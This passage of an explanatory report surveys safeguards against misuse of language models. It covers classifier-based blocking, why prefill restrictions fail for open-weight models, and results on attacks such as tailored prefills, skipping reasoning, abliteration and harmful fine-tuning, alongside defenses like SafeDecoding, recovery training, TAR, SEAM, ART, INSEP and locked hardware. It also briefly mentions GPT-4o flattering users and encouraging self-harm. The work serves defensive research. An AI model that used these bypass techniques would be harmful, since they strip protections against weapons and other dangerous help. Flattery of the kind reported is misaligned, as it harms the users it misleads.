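2. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block it.

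The researchers ran this system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic for a month starting in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, or one request in 2,000. It used about 3.5% as much computing as the old design.

In about 1,736 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. This is strong evidence that the system is hard to break. Testers found two serious weaknesses in the plain exchange classifier, but that difference is too small to prove that the new system is safer. An intermediate version had also passed its test without a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the test program later found some with considerable effort and automated tools. The research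 covers attacks through the prompt, so it doesn't measure how well the classifiers would catch a reply that began with a prefill.

Wei and colleagues warned in 2023 that a filter less capable than the model it guards can miss threats that the model can interpret, such as a request in code. A probe may partly avoid this problem because it reads the guarded model's internal state. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of the probe and an external classifier agreed less closely than those of two external classifiers. They also found that combining the probe with an external classifier caught more attacks than either alone.

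A classifier needs a threshold for what it blocks. Anthropic says its classifiers also block a "safety margin" of benign and low-risk requests to be more certain of catching dangerous ones, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It runs the classifiers alongside access controls, safety training and later monitoring of traffic. Monitoring helps against the 100 attempts in the example above because a provider can notice an account that keeps triggering the classifier.

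The classifiers also cover only certain subjects. Those Anthropic added for Fable 5 respond to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation attempts, and the development of rival frontier models. A request for help with ordinary fraud would not normally trigger them, so the restriction on prefills and the model's own training matter more for such requests.

Because these safeguards are separate from the weights, a provider can offer one model with different levels of protection. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, have identical weights, but Fable 5.1 has stricter classifiers for general use. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak against Fable 5.1, though it acknowledges that the classifiers still block some legitimate work.

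When Fable 5.1's classifiers detect a restricted subject, an older model takes over the conversation. Opus 4.8 handles cybersecurity, and Opus 5 handles biology and AI research. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 with its classifiers behaved slightly worse overall than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older models answered some requests that the newer model would have refused. Anthropic adds that the older models may be less able to give dangerous help.

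## Why the restriction cannot follow downloadable weights

A provider that rejects prefills does so in the software on its own servers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it with other software that accepts them. The developer can't build the same check into the weights, because a model's predictions depend on the text it receives and not on who wrote that text.

### What a download contains

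The weights compute next-token probabilities from the preceding tokens, regardless of who wrote them. The simplified model agrees to a harmful request 2% of the time and, after agreeing, gives harmful content 90% of the time. If an attacker writes the same agreement as a prefill, the model processes the same tokens as if it had agreed itself, so the chance of harmful content is still 90%. Without a prefill, an attacker could sample until the model agreed, which would take 50 tries on average.

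A developer might try to mark genuine replies, for example by training the model to continue a reply only after a secret token that trusted software inserts. But a local user needs that software to run the model and can copy the token from it. *ChatBug* (2024) identifies a similar weakness in chat templates: the model should follow the template's format, but users don't have to. A host can assemble the sequence itself and stop users from writing the markers between turns, but a local user can edit or ignore the template.

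Training can still make a model refuse to continue a response after a harmful opening, and this behavior stays in the weights that people download. But the model reacts to what the opening contains, and has no way to reject it on the grounds that a user wrote it.

The sampler, filters and reasoning format are also separate from the weights. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) recommend releasing filters alongside open weights, but warn that anyone with the model can trivially disable them.

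A developer also can't correct the problem later. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do after release: monitor use, limit how fast people send requests, investigate abuse, update safeguards, cut off users and withdraw the model. The developer loses all these powers over a downloaded copy. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering the files, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

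### SafeDecoding: a defense the user has to run

Decoding can also make a model safer. Xu and colleagues designed SafeDecoding to counter jailbreak prompts by making refusal more likely at the start of a reply. It uses the original model and an "expert" copy with stronger refusal training. To build the expert, they gave the original model 36 harmful requests, used GPT-4 to select the replies that properly refused, and trained the copy on those replies.

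When a user sends a request, the software gets next-token probabilities from both models. It keeps a small set of tokens that rank highly for both, and gives each token $t$ the score

$$P(t) = p(t) + \alpha\,[p'(t) - p(t)]$$

where $p$ is the original model's probability, $p'$ is the expert's, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the difference between them gets. The software then rescales the scores to add up to 1. In their main tests, the researchers set $\alpha$ to 3.

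Suppose a jailbreak prompt has raised the original model's probability of agreement to 70%, leaving 30% for refusal, while the expert gives each 50%. Agreement then scores 0.7 + 3 × (0.5 − 0.7) = 0.1, and refusal scores 0.3 + 3 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.9. The combined system refuses nine times out of ten, although neither model alone would refuse more than half the time.

SafeDecoding does this only for the first two tokens and then returns to ordinary decoding. Using it throughout would slow the model down and make it too cautious with harmless requests. Like a prefill, the method relies on the first few tokens shaping the rest of the response.

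SafeDecoding worked well against jailbreak prompts, cutting the success rates of six kinds of jailbreak against Vicuna-7B from 40–100% to 0–9%. Those figures come from a keyword check, but GPT-4's harmfulness ratings of the replies also fell sharply. Generation took 7% longer on Vicuna and 3% longer on Llama 2, and both models lost little of their general ability. In 31 of 250 replies, however, the model refused at first and then complied.

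A host can run SafeDecoding on every request, and its users can't turn it off. But SafeDecoding leaves the original weights unchanged, so anyone who loads them into an ordinary program on their own computer gets ordinary decoding. To get the protection, they would have to obtain the expert model and run SafeDecoding's decoding procedure, and someone looking for harmful answers has no reason to do that.

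The developer could publish the expert instead of the original, so that everyone who downloaded it got a model with the extra refusal training. But the protection would then depend on how well that training withstood a user who controls the opening text and can change the weights.

### Prefills against 50 open-weight models

Struppek and colleagues ran the largest test of what users can do with this control, trying prefills on 50 models from six developers, including Meta, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Thirteen of the models were base models. Most of the 179 harmful requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

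An openly available model with its refusals removed wrote most of the prefills, so preparing them required no special access. One judge model scored each reply from 0 to 5 on how much it would help with the harmful goal, and a reply needed at least 4 to count. A second judge labeled each reply harmful or not. Neither judge saw the prefill, so an agreeable opening could not make a reply look more harmful than it was.

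**Two ways to count success.** Let $S(i,a)$ be 1 if at least one of the five versions of prefill kind $a$ succeeds on request $i$, and 0 otherwise. For $n$ requests, the two main rates are

$$\text{best kind} = \max_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(i,a) \qquad \text{any kind} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_a S(i,a)$$

The best-kind rate assumes the attacker uses one kind of prefill for every request, with five tries at each. The any-kind rate assumes the attacker can try all 23 kinds on each request, for up to 115 tries. If one kind works on half the requests and another works on the other half, the best-kind rate is 50% and the any-kind rate is 100%.

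For the five-try rate without a prefill, the researchers split the 115 replies to each request into 23 groups and reported the best-scoring group. The results for six large models were:

| Model | No prefill, 5 tries | No prefill, 115 tries | Best kind of prefill, 5 tries | Any kind of prefill, 115 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.6% | 83.2% | 96.1% | 99.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 16.2% | 73.7% | 96.1% |
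| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8% | 8.9% | 91.6% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning skipped | 14.5% | 29.6% | 90.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 7.3% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 0.6% | 32.4% | 75.4% |

The figures in the last column are the highest partly because it allows so many tries. If each try had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 10% after five tries and 90% after 115. So a rate near 100% doesn't mean that a typical prefill works nearly every time.

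But the number of tries can't explain most of the difference between the columns with and without prefills. Kimi-K2-Thinking gave a harmful answer to 8.9% of requests in 115 tries without a prefill, and to 91.6% in five tries with the best kind of prefill. Some of the prefills' advantage may come from variety, because the 115 tries without a prefill all used the same input, while the tries with prefills used 115 different openings.

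A prefill can raise the success rate even on a base model, which has no refusal training to defeat. On the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, the best kind of prefill raised the five-try success rate from 47.5% to 89.4%. A base model may continue a request with more questions or unrelated text, and a prefill probably helps by starting the answer. The same effect may explain some of the rise on other models.

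**Larger models were no safer.** Greater size made some models less likely to answer harmful requests without a prefill, but it gave them no clear protection once the attacker used one:

| Model | Parameters | No prefill, 115 tries | Best kind of prefill | Any kind of prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Instruct | 1 billion | 88.8% | 87.2% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 8 billion | 93.3% | 93.3% | 98.3% |
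| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 70 billion | 81.0% | 93.3% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 405 billion | 67.0% | 91.1% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-2507 Thinking | 4 billion | 1.1% | 25.7% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-2507 Thinking | 30 billion | 1.7% | 28.5% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-2507 Thinking | 235 billion | 1.7% | 43.0% | 84.4% |

The any-kind rates for Llama are so close to 100% that differences between the models could be missed. The best-kind rates are lower, so differences are easier to see, but they don't fall steadily with size either. Among the Qwen3-2507 Thinking models, the largest was the most vulnerable. Struppek and colleagues conclude that training matters more than the number of parameters.

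The best-known prefill, a short promise to help, had an average success rate of only 19.6% on the six large models, even with five tries per request. Prefills that agreed and named the subject of the request averaged 47.1%, and the most effective kind averaged 73.7%.

This fits the earlier evidence that a model continues the particular text an opening has started. An opening that introduces the subject leaves fewer possible continuations than a general promise, which a refusal can still follow. The position of the prefill may also matter, because on four of the six models the researchers put it at the start of the reasoning, where the model could still reconsider the request before it answered. The researchers measured the difference between the kinds of prefill but did not test either explanation.

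A developer who tests a model only with openings that express generic agreement could therefore seriously underestimate the risk. Openings that disrupted the text by reversing words, breaking up sentences or inserting symbols were among the least effective.

### Reasoning as a safeguard the user can skip

Two of the models resisted prefills better than the rest. When the researchers placed prefills at the start of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, the most effective kind succeeded on 17.3% of requests, and at least one kind succeeded on 25.1%. The model usually explained briefly why it couldn't allow the request, then refused.

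That resistance depended on the reasoning stage. When the researchers left the stage empty and put the prefill at the start of the answer, the rates rose to 90.5% and 100%. Skipping the stage made the model less resistant even without a prefill. In 115 tries per request, it gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of requests when it could reason and to 29.6% when it couldn't. A host can require this model to reason before every answer, but a local user can skip that stage.

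Skipping the reasoning stage doesn't always help an attacker. When the researchers skipped DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the success rate of attacks without a prefill fell from 83.2% to 14.0%. One likely reason is that in successful attacks on DeepSeek-R1 and several other reasoning models, most of the harmful content was in the reasoning, and a refusal often followed. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successes because the reasoning often contained organized instructions or working code. A provider that hides the reasoning would have shown users only the refusal, but someone running the model can read everything it generates.

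The other resistant model was Qwen3-Next Thinking, with rates of 32.4% for the best kind and 75.4% for any kind. These figures depend heavily on the rule that both judges had to agree about the same reply. With only one judge scoring, the best kind succeeded on 87.7% or 97.2% of requests, depending on the judge. Requiring agreement guards against one judge's mistakes, but it may also leave out many harmful replies, so the 32.4% rate is weak evidence that the model is safe. For gpt-oss-120b with its reasoning intact, the stricter judge alone gave a best-kind rate of 19.6%, close to the combined figure, so that model's resistance is better established.

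An attacker who makes a model skip its reasoning may get worse answers to difficult problems. Struppek and colleagues tested this on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems on which gpt-oss-120b normally scores 96.2%. When the model skipped its reasoning, almost every kind of prefill lowered its score, by 10 to 54 percentage points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the average loss was 14.8 points.

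Most of this loss probably comes from skipping the reasoning, not from the prefill itself. The Qwen3-Next models lost little or no accuracy on the mathematics problems with most kinds of prefill. Qwen3-Next Thinking also mostly went on to reason despite attempts to make it skip that step.

The loss of capability hinders an attacker who wants help with a long technical problem, but it may matter very little to one who wants facts the model already knows. Most of the harmful requests in the study were for such facts, and Struppek and colleagues did not test complex technical requests.

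An attacker can also avoid most of the loss. The researchers wrote an opening to match the way gpt-oss-120b usually reasons, which let them keep the reasoning stage. This opening succeeded on 92.2% of requests, reduced the mathematics score by only 4.8 points and produced longer harmful answers than the general prefills. They say this took little effort. A tailored opening for Qwen3-Next Thinking raised the best success rate from 32.4% to 54.8%, and to 83.8% when they also cut the model's reasoning short.

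These rates measure how often the models gave detailed answers that looked harmful, and some of those answers may be wrong. The researchers did not check the facts, which would have required experts in sensitive subjects. They expect most answers to be largely correct because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions. This guess is reasonable for common knowledge but weaker for specialized weapons work, where models may be less accurate and an error could make instructions useless.

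### Why one host's rules don't protect other copies

A company that hosts an open-weight model can still restrict its own copy, as AWS Bedrock did when it rejected prefills for DeepSeek-R1. It can also monitor users and close accounts, just as the host of a closed model can.

A host's restriction protects against people who use whichever service is convenient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove an open model's safeguards, and that the main concern is highly motivated attackers. The restriction is least useful against those attackers, since they can download the model or find another host.

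How easily an attacker can run an open-weight model depends partly on its size. People often shrink models by storing each parameter in four bits. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model then need about 4 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, needs about 336 gigabytes, more than four times the memory of one of the 80-gigabyte chips that Struppek and colleagues used. Few people own a machine with that much memory, but an attacker can rent one. Companies that rent out computers don't normally control how their customers generate text, so the attacker has the same freedom as on their own machine.

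Smaller models spread easily. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 2 million public models by 2025, and that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on consumer hardware. Nobody has to agree on a common rule for these copies, and the developer may not know they exist.

A developer can keep the restriction for a while by delaying the release of the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend staged deployment, in which the developer offers partial access first and watches for unexpected uses. The developer can then strengthen the model's training or decide not to publish the weights, options it loses once the weights are public.

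*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes offering the most capable models only through a host and allowing open weights for less capable ones, because open release lets people run models privately, adapt them to neglected languages and audit them independently. The host could then still restrict decoding for the most dangerous systems, but only because those systems would never be open-weight.

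### Locked hardware and encrypted weights

A developer could try to send people a model that runs on their own machines but only in approved ways. Several groups have proposed technology for this, mostly to protect weights from theft. To preserve restrictions on decoding, the technology would have to control how people run the model as well as who can read the weights.

*CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a system in which the developer distributes an encrypted model file, so that someone who only copies the file can't use it. An authorized user who runs the model on their own ordinary computer controls both the software that decrypts the weights and the memory that holds them afterward. Encrypting the file alone therefore doesn't stop that user from changing how the model generates text.

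Other schemes publish a transformed version of the weights that produces the same answers, and withhold the originals. In *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) recovered the original weights from TaylorMLP, a prominent example that deliberately makes the model up to eight times slower. They attribute this weakness to a lack of rigorous security definitions, and propose several.

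Even a perfect scheme of this kind would leave prefills available. In the same paper's notation, a developer turns the original weights $W$ into a released version $W'$, and the scheme counts as correct only if

$$\text{Run}'(W', x) \approx \text{Run}(W, x)$$

for an input $x$. (The full definition also includes a public key.) The user chooses $x$, and for a language model $x$ can include the start of the assistant's reply. So if the released version accepts any sequence, it will continue a prefill just as the original would, whether or not anyone can recover $W$.

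Proposals to prevent modification have the same gap. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests encrypting parameters so that only people with a key can modify the model, though it describes such methods as early-stage and technically demanding. Encryption could make it harder to retrain a model for harmful purposes, but it would not prevent prefilling, which doesn't change the parameters.

To keep the restriction, the developer has to protect the chat template and decoding software together with the weights. One way is to run all three in a hardware enclave, an isolated part of a processor that other programs on the machine can't read. As Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains, the manufacturer builds secret keys into the chip, and the chip uses them to encrypt data that leaves the processor.

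NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes how a model provider can use this technology on a machine that somebody else operates:

1. The provider builds and signs a software package, encrypts the model and sets the conditions for releasing the key.
2. The operator starts the approved package on the protected hardware.
3. The hardware produces evidence of what is running, a process called attestation.
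4. The provider's key system releases the decryption key only if the evidence shows approved software on approved hardware.

If the approved package included a check for prefills, the user couldn't remove it without changing the package, and the key system would then not release the key. The package could also fix the sampling settings, run an output classifier and require the model to reason. In principle, the user could run the model on hardware in the next room and still have no more control over its replies than a customer of a hosted service.

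The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) shows that part of this works. The institute and the company Mithril Security built a demonstration in which a model's owner leases it to an untrusted borrower. The model runs inside an enclave on the borrower's machine. The owner keeps the weights hidden, receives reliable reports of how much the borrower uses the model and can switch it off. The institute says the demonstration isn't necessarily ready for real use, because it ran on slow general-purpose processors and still needed defenses against some hardware attacks.

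Speed is a serious obstacle for large models. Most existing enclaves run on ordinary processors, and Gomes cites tests of DeepSeek models in which graphics chips were on average 12 times as fast. Newer graphics chips, including NVIDIA's H100, also have protections, which could narrow the gap. Purely cryptographic methods calculate on data that stays encrypted throughout, so they would remove the need to trust the hardware, but Google DeepMind considers them still too inefficient for large language models.

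Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that the hardware has to be secure because calculating a reply requires full access to the inputs and the weights. So without those cryptographic methods, the weights have to exist in usable form somewhere on the user's machine. If the user extracts them even once, anyone can run the copy elsewhere. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) makes the same point about enclaves in general, which protect a model only while it stays on the trusted platform.

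**Tying a model to particular chips.** Some researchers want to make stolen weights less useful on other hardware. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford and Saravanan (2024) showed that a model can depend on features of a particular chip, such as how many clock cycles its arithmetic takes. They aim to make unauthorized use inconvenient, and accept that someone could get around the lock by substantially adjusting the model. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes using enclaves to license weights to a single device. Either method could limit copying, but a user with an approved device could still write a prefill unless its software prevented it.

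A more ambitious plan would put controls on AI chips in general. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can inspect everything going in and out. The earlier *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) lists requiring exported weights to be encrypted as one possible use of this design, but says the design needs more research to become secure and effective enough.

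Gomes sees this kind of hardware as a way to keep weights openly available while governing the machines that run them. Gomes argues that banning open weights would push users toward unmonitored services and equipment, and would make countries that lack their own computing infrastructure dependent on foreign companies. Under the proposed rules, new chips would keep records of large training runs, check in periodically with an authority and tie the most capable models to approved installations. Machines without a permanent internet connection could use licenses that they verify offline and renew from time to time.

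These rules would do little to prevent prefills. Gomes designed them to leave people free to deploy models as they choose, so a user could still write the start of a model's reply on a compliant chip. A stricter rule could require approved decoding software, but chips already in use would remain outside the system for years, and small models don't need new chips. Gomes considers adoption a bigger problem than the technology, because the plan depends on cooperation from a few chip companies and the governments that regulate them.

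Locked hardware could therefore preserve restrictions on decoding for a model that its developer has never released in usable form. But such a model wouldn't be open-weight, because people could run it only on approved machines with approved software. They would keep some benefits of a local model, such as not sending private data to a provider, but they couldn't study the weights, retrain the model or change how it generates text, and the developer could still switch it off. Locking a new model also wouldn't restrict the unlocked ones that people have already downloaded.

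## Safeguards built into the weights, and how they hold up

Safeguards in the weights stay with a downloaded model, but the user can edit those weights or train them further. Developers have tried training models to switch to a refusal partway through a reply, making refusals harder to remove, and keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

### Training a model to go back to refusing

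To make refusal training less shallow, Qi and colleagues wrote artificial replies that start harmfully and then refuse. Each example joins a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and a refusal $r$. The refusal may start in the middle of a sentence, so the text isn't even coherent. They then trained the Llama 2-7B chat model to minimize

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log P(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log P(y' \mid x')\right]$$

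Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the training examples. The first term shrinks as a refusal becomes more likely after a harmful opening. The second term keeps the model's ordinary behavior from changing, using harmless requests $x'$ and the answers $y'$ that the model gave before this training. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and used 256 harmful examples. Half the time $k$ was 0, which amounts to ordinary refusal training, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100.

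| Attack | Success before | Success after recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied sampling parameters | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Computer-searched suffix added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The training only slightly reduced the quality of the model's answers in ordinary use. An automatic judge rated them better than those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before the training.

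In the earlier two-opening example, replies that opened with agreement were harmful 90% of the time. Suppose recovery training cuts that to 10%. An attacker who forces the model to open with agreement then gets harmful content 10% of the time, but someone running the model locally can try as often as they like. If the tries were independent, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 20 tries would be 88%.

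The protection also weakens as the prefill gets longer. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested the baseline Deep Alignment, which refused only about 40% of the time after 500 tokens of harmful text. Few attackers will have 500 tokens of a harmful answer to start from, because strong models rarely produce that much harmful text. The paper's own method kept refusals near 100% by checking the model's internal state at an inserted marker. That check runs in the software around the model, so a local user can leave it out.

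Newer models don't necessarily do better. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), prefills succeeded on 44.5% of 384 harmful requests to a version of Qwen3-8B trained for deeper refusal. The rate was 47.4% for the original model and 69% to 73% for versions that used earlier methods of preserving safety. Xue and colleagues object that recovery training is expensive and can't cover every harmful question. Cost seems a weak objection when the training uses only 256 examples, but coverage is a real concern.

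Recovery training doesn't stop someone from training the model again. Qi and colleagues found that their model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) on harmful examples, although the attack was often less successful than before. They also designed a form of fine-tuning that limits how much the first few tokens of a reply can change. Training on 100 harmful examples raised the attack's success rate to 88.9% with standard fine-tuning, but to only 4.6% with this method. A company that sells fine-tuning on its own servers could adopt the method, but an attacker with the weights would use standard fine-tuning instead.

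### Noticing a prefill is different from resisting it

A model might be able to tell from the style or content of a prefill that it didn't write the text. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this, measuring detection and resistance separately. Detection is whether a model can identify inserted text when asked, and resistance is whether its reply departs from that text.

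For their main test, the researchers used 1,527 low-stakes choices, such as one between independent and blockbuster video games. They avoided harmful requests because a model might reject a harmful opening for its content without detecting that someone else wrote it. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings, then inserted text favoring the option the model had not chosen, either as reasoning, as the start of the answer or as an earlier assistant message.

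Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where the text was, and never disowned text it had written. When reasoning was inserted, it returned to its original preference 48.6% of the time. Across all models and conditions, though, detection and resistance were almost unrelated (correlation 0.08). When the inserted text began the answer, Opus 4.5 flagged it but followed it anyway in 28% of cases. When the text was an invented earlier message, the model more often resisted without flagging anything, which happened in 28% of cases.

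Models detected inserted text mostly by its style, but whether they resisted it depended mostly on whether it went against their preferences. Detection fell when the text imitated the model's own answers, so an attacker could probably avoid it. Models also rarely mentioned the tampering unprompted. When the researchers replaced earlier replies in a conversation and asked the model to continue, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever remarked on the change.

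Noticing a prefill therefore helps only if it also changes what the model writes. Recovery training directly trains the model to resist prefills, without requiring it to work out where the harmful text came from.

### Abliteration

A user with the weights can also remove refusals permanently, without further training, through a method called abliteration. In many chat models, harmful and harmless requests produce internal states that differ in a consistent direction, and the model's refusals depend heavily on that direction. The attacker estimates this direction by comparing the two groups of states, then edits the weights so that the network no longer adds anything along it. The result is an ordinary model file that needs no prefill and can be shared by anyone. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, notes that fully automated tools are public and that Hugging Face hosts many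 edited models.

Developers designed the best-known forms of tamper-resistant training to stop a different attack, fine-tuning on harmful examples. These include Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) and SEAM, which makes a model "self-destruct" under attack.

TAR rehearses the attack. During training, the software repeatedly simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning and measures how harmful the model has become. It then adjusts the original weights $\theta$ to reduce

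$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[L(\theta_{\text{attack}})\right]$$

where $\theta_{\text{attack}}$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack and $L$ is lower when the attacked model still prefers to refuse. A separate term preserves ordinary ability.

SEAM tries to make the attack backfire. Training lowers a model's error, or loss, by moving the weights against a gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Let $g_h$ be the gradient for harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient for harmless ones. A small step of size $\eta$ toward harmful answers changes the loss on harmless answers by about

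$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\,\|g_b\|\,\|g_h\|\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. SEAM pushes $\cos\varphi$ toward −1, so each step toward harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried two attacks that involve no training. They used Llama-3.1-8B and public sets of harmful requests, with these success rates on two of the sets:

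| Requests | Safeguard | No attack | Generic prefill | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | None added | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| BeaverTails | None added | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |

SEAM made almost no difference to abliteration on AdvBench. It penalizes training the model toward harmful answers, and abliteration involves no training. Kuo and colleagues argue that these safeguards leave the harmful knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to get past the refusal.

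The low prefill figures are weak evidence of resistance because Kuo and colleagues used just one short, generic phrase. It succeeded on only 10% of AdvBench requests even without an added safeguard, while Struppek and colleagues' most effective kind of prefill succeeded on 93% of their requests to the same model.

In the abliteration figures, a request counts as a success if any of 96 versions of the edit worked. A single version would usually do worse, but an attacker can pick a good one in advance. One version, chosen using separate requests, succeeded on 84% of AdvBench requests to the SEAM model. On a third set of requests, HarmBench, the best single version picked in advance succeeded on only 8%, but five versions together reached 90%.

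TAR looks stronger, but it also made the model less capable. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the original model scored 68.0%, the SEAM model 63.0% and the TAR model 47.4%. Guessing would score 25%, so TAR lost nearly half of the model's margin over guessing. A damaged model may give fewer harmful answers partly because it is worse at answering questions of any kind.

The results for TAR also vary a lot within the paper. Abliteration succeeded on 33% of HarmBench requests in one table and 77% in another. In a later comparison on BeaverTails, it succeeded at least 79% of the time against each of five fine-tuning defenses, including TAR, compared with 26% in the main results. The setups may differ, but the 26% shouldn't reassure a developer much.

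### Training against abliteration

Kuo and colleagues' own remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), applies TAR's idea to abliteration. At each training step, ART abliterates a copy of the model, then adjusts the original so that the abliterated copy becomes less likely to give harmful answers. They report a typical reduction in attack success of 10% to 20%, although individual results varied widely. On Gemma3-1B, ART alone cut abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49%. Adding ART to SEAM cut the rate from 80% to 64%, and adding it to TAR cut the rate from 76% to 55%.

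The main drawback was more refusals of harmless requests, which rose from 0% to 11% with ART alone and from 3% to 9% with SEAM, but fell from 13.5% to 5% with TAR. ART didn't help against fine-tuning, which still succeeded about 77% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B. Combining ART with TAR lowered that to 43%, but abliteration still succeeded on 67% of requests.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes a related method that trains a model to refuse both while the refusal direction is missing and after a harmful opening. This makes sense because an attacker with the weights can remove the direction and supply the opening together.

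All of this training leaves the refusal direction where an attacker can find it. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), at J.P. Morgan, try to make it hard to find. Their method, *INSEP*, reduces how clearly harmful and harmless requests separate along the direction that abliteration would remove. The measure is

$$d = \frac{(m_H - m_B)^2}{v_H + v_B}$$

where $m_H$ and $m_B$ are the two groups' average positions along that direction and $v_H$ and $v_B$ are their variances. If the averages are 4 apart and each variance is 1, $d$ is 8. If training brings the averages to 1 apart, $d$ falls to 0.5 and the groups mostly overlap. At every step, the software picks the requests that are still easiest to separate and trains on those. Other terms preserve the model's normal answers and its refusals, including refusals after a prefilled agreement, as in Qi and colleagues' training. The model can then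 keep refusing only by relying on something other than the direction the attacker removes.

The team compared INSEP with six other defenses on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, using four kinds of weight edit and a prefill. They didn't judge a defense by harm alone, because a model that produces gibberish is harmless too. Their combined score is

$$(1 - H) \times \min(C,\, D,\, 1 - R) \times \min(1,\, M/M_0)$$

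$H$ is the average harm under the five attacks, as a classifier scored it from 0 to 1. $C$ is the share of coherent replies, $D$ the share that address the question, and $R$ the rate of refusing harmless requests. $M/M_0$ is the share of the original MMLU score that the model keeps. Some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B show why the extra terms matter:

| Defense | Harm, worst weight edit | Harm, prefill | Replies that address the question | Combined score |
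|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.10 | 99% | 0.47 |
| ART | 0.60 | 0.30 | 97% | 0.61 |
| AMRA | 0.06 | 0.12 | 53% | 0.42 |
| INSEP | 0.17 | 0.02 | 99.5% | 0.86 |

AMRA, which disguises the refusal signal, looks safest against weight edits, but with it almost half of the model's replies didn't address the question. ART made this model more vulnerable to prefills, which it did not do in Kuo and colleagues' tests on Gemma. Averaged over all eight models, INSEP scored 0.80, compared with 0.56 for the next best defense and 0.47 for no defense. Every defense except INSEP did worse than no defense on at least one model.

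Brugere and colleagues didn't test INSEP against fine-tuning, the attack that TAR and SEAM address. Their simulated attackers mostly estimated the refusal direction from prompts that overlapped with INSEP's training data, though the paper reports that the defense also held against an attacker with entirely separate prompts. None of the attackers searched for a new direction by optimizing against the defended model. Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that INSEP makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out.

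### Newer models are not reliably harder to edit

If developers' safety training were becoming harder to remove, abliteration should work less well on recent models. The developer of arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA), a newer editing technique, says that standard abliteration increasingly fails. ARA searches for weight changes that make the model process harmful requests more like harmless ones, instead of estimating a refusal direction.

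Young compared an older and a newer model in each of five pairs, editing all ten with direction-based methods and with ARA under the same nominal search budget. An AI judge then counted how many of 972 harmful requests each edited model still refused. A positive figure below means that the newer model kept more of its refusals:

| Older and newer model | Direction-based methods | ARA |
|---|---|---|
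| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +11 points | +34 points |
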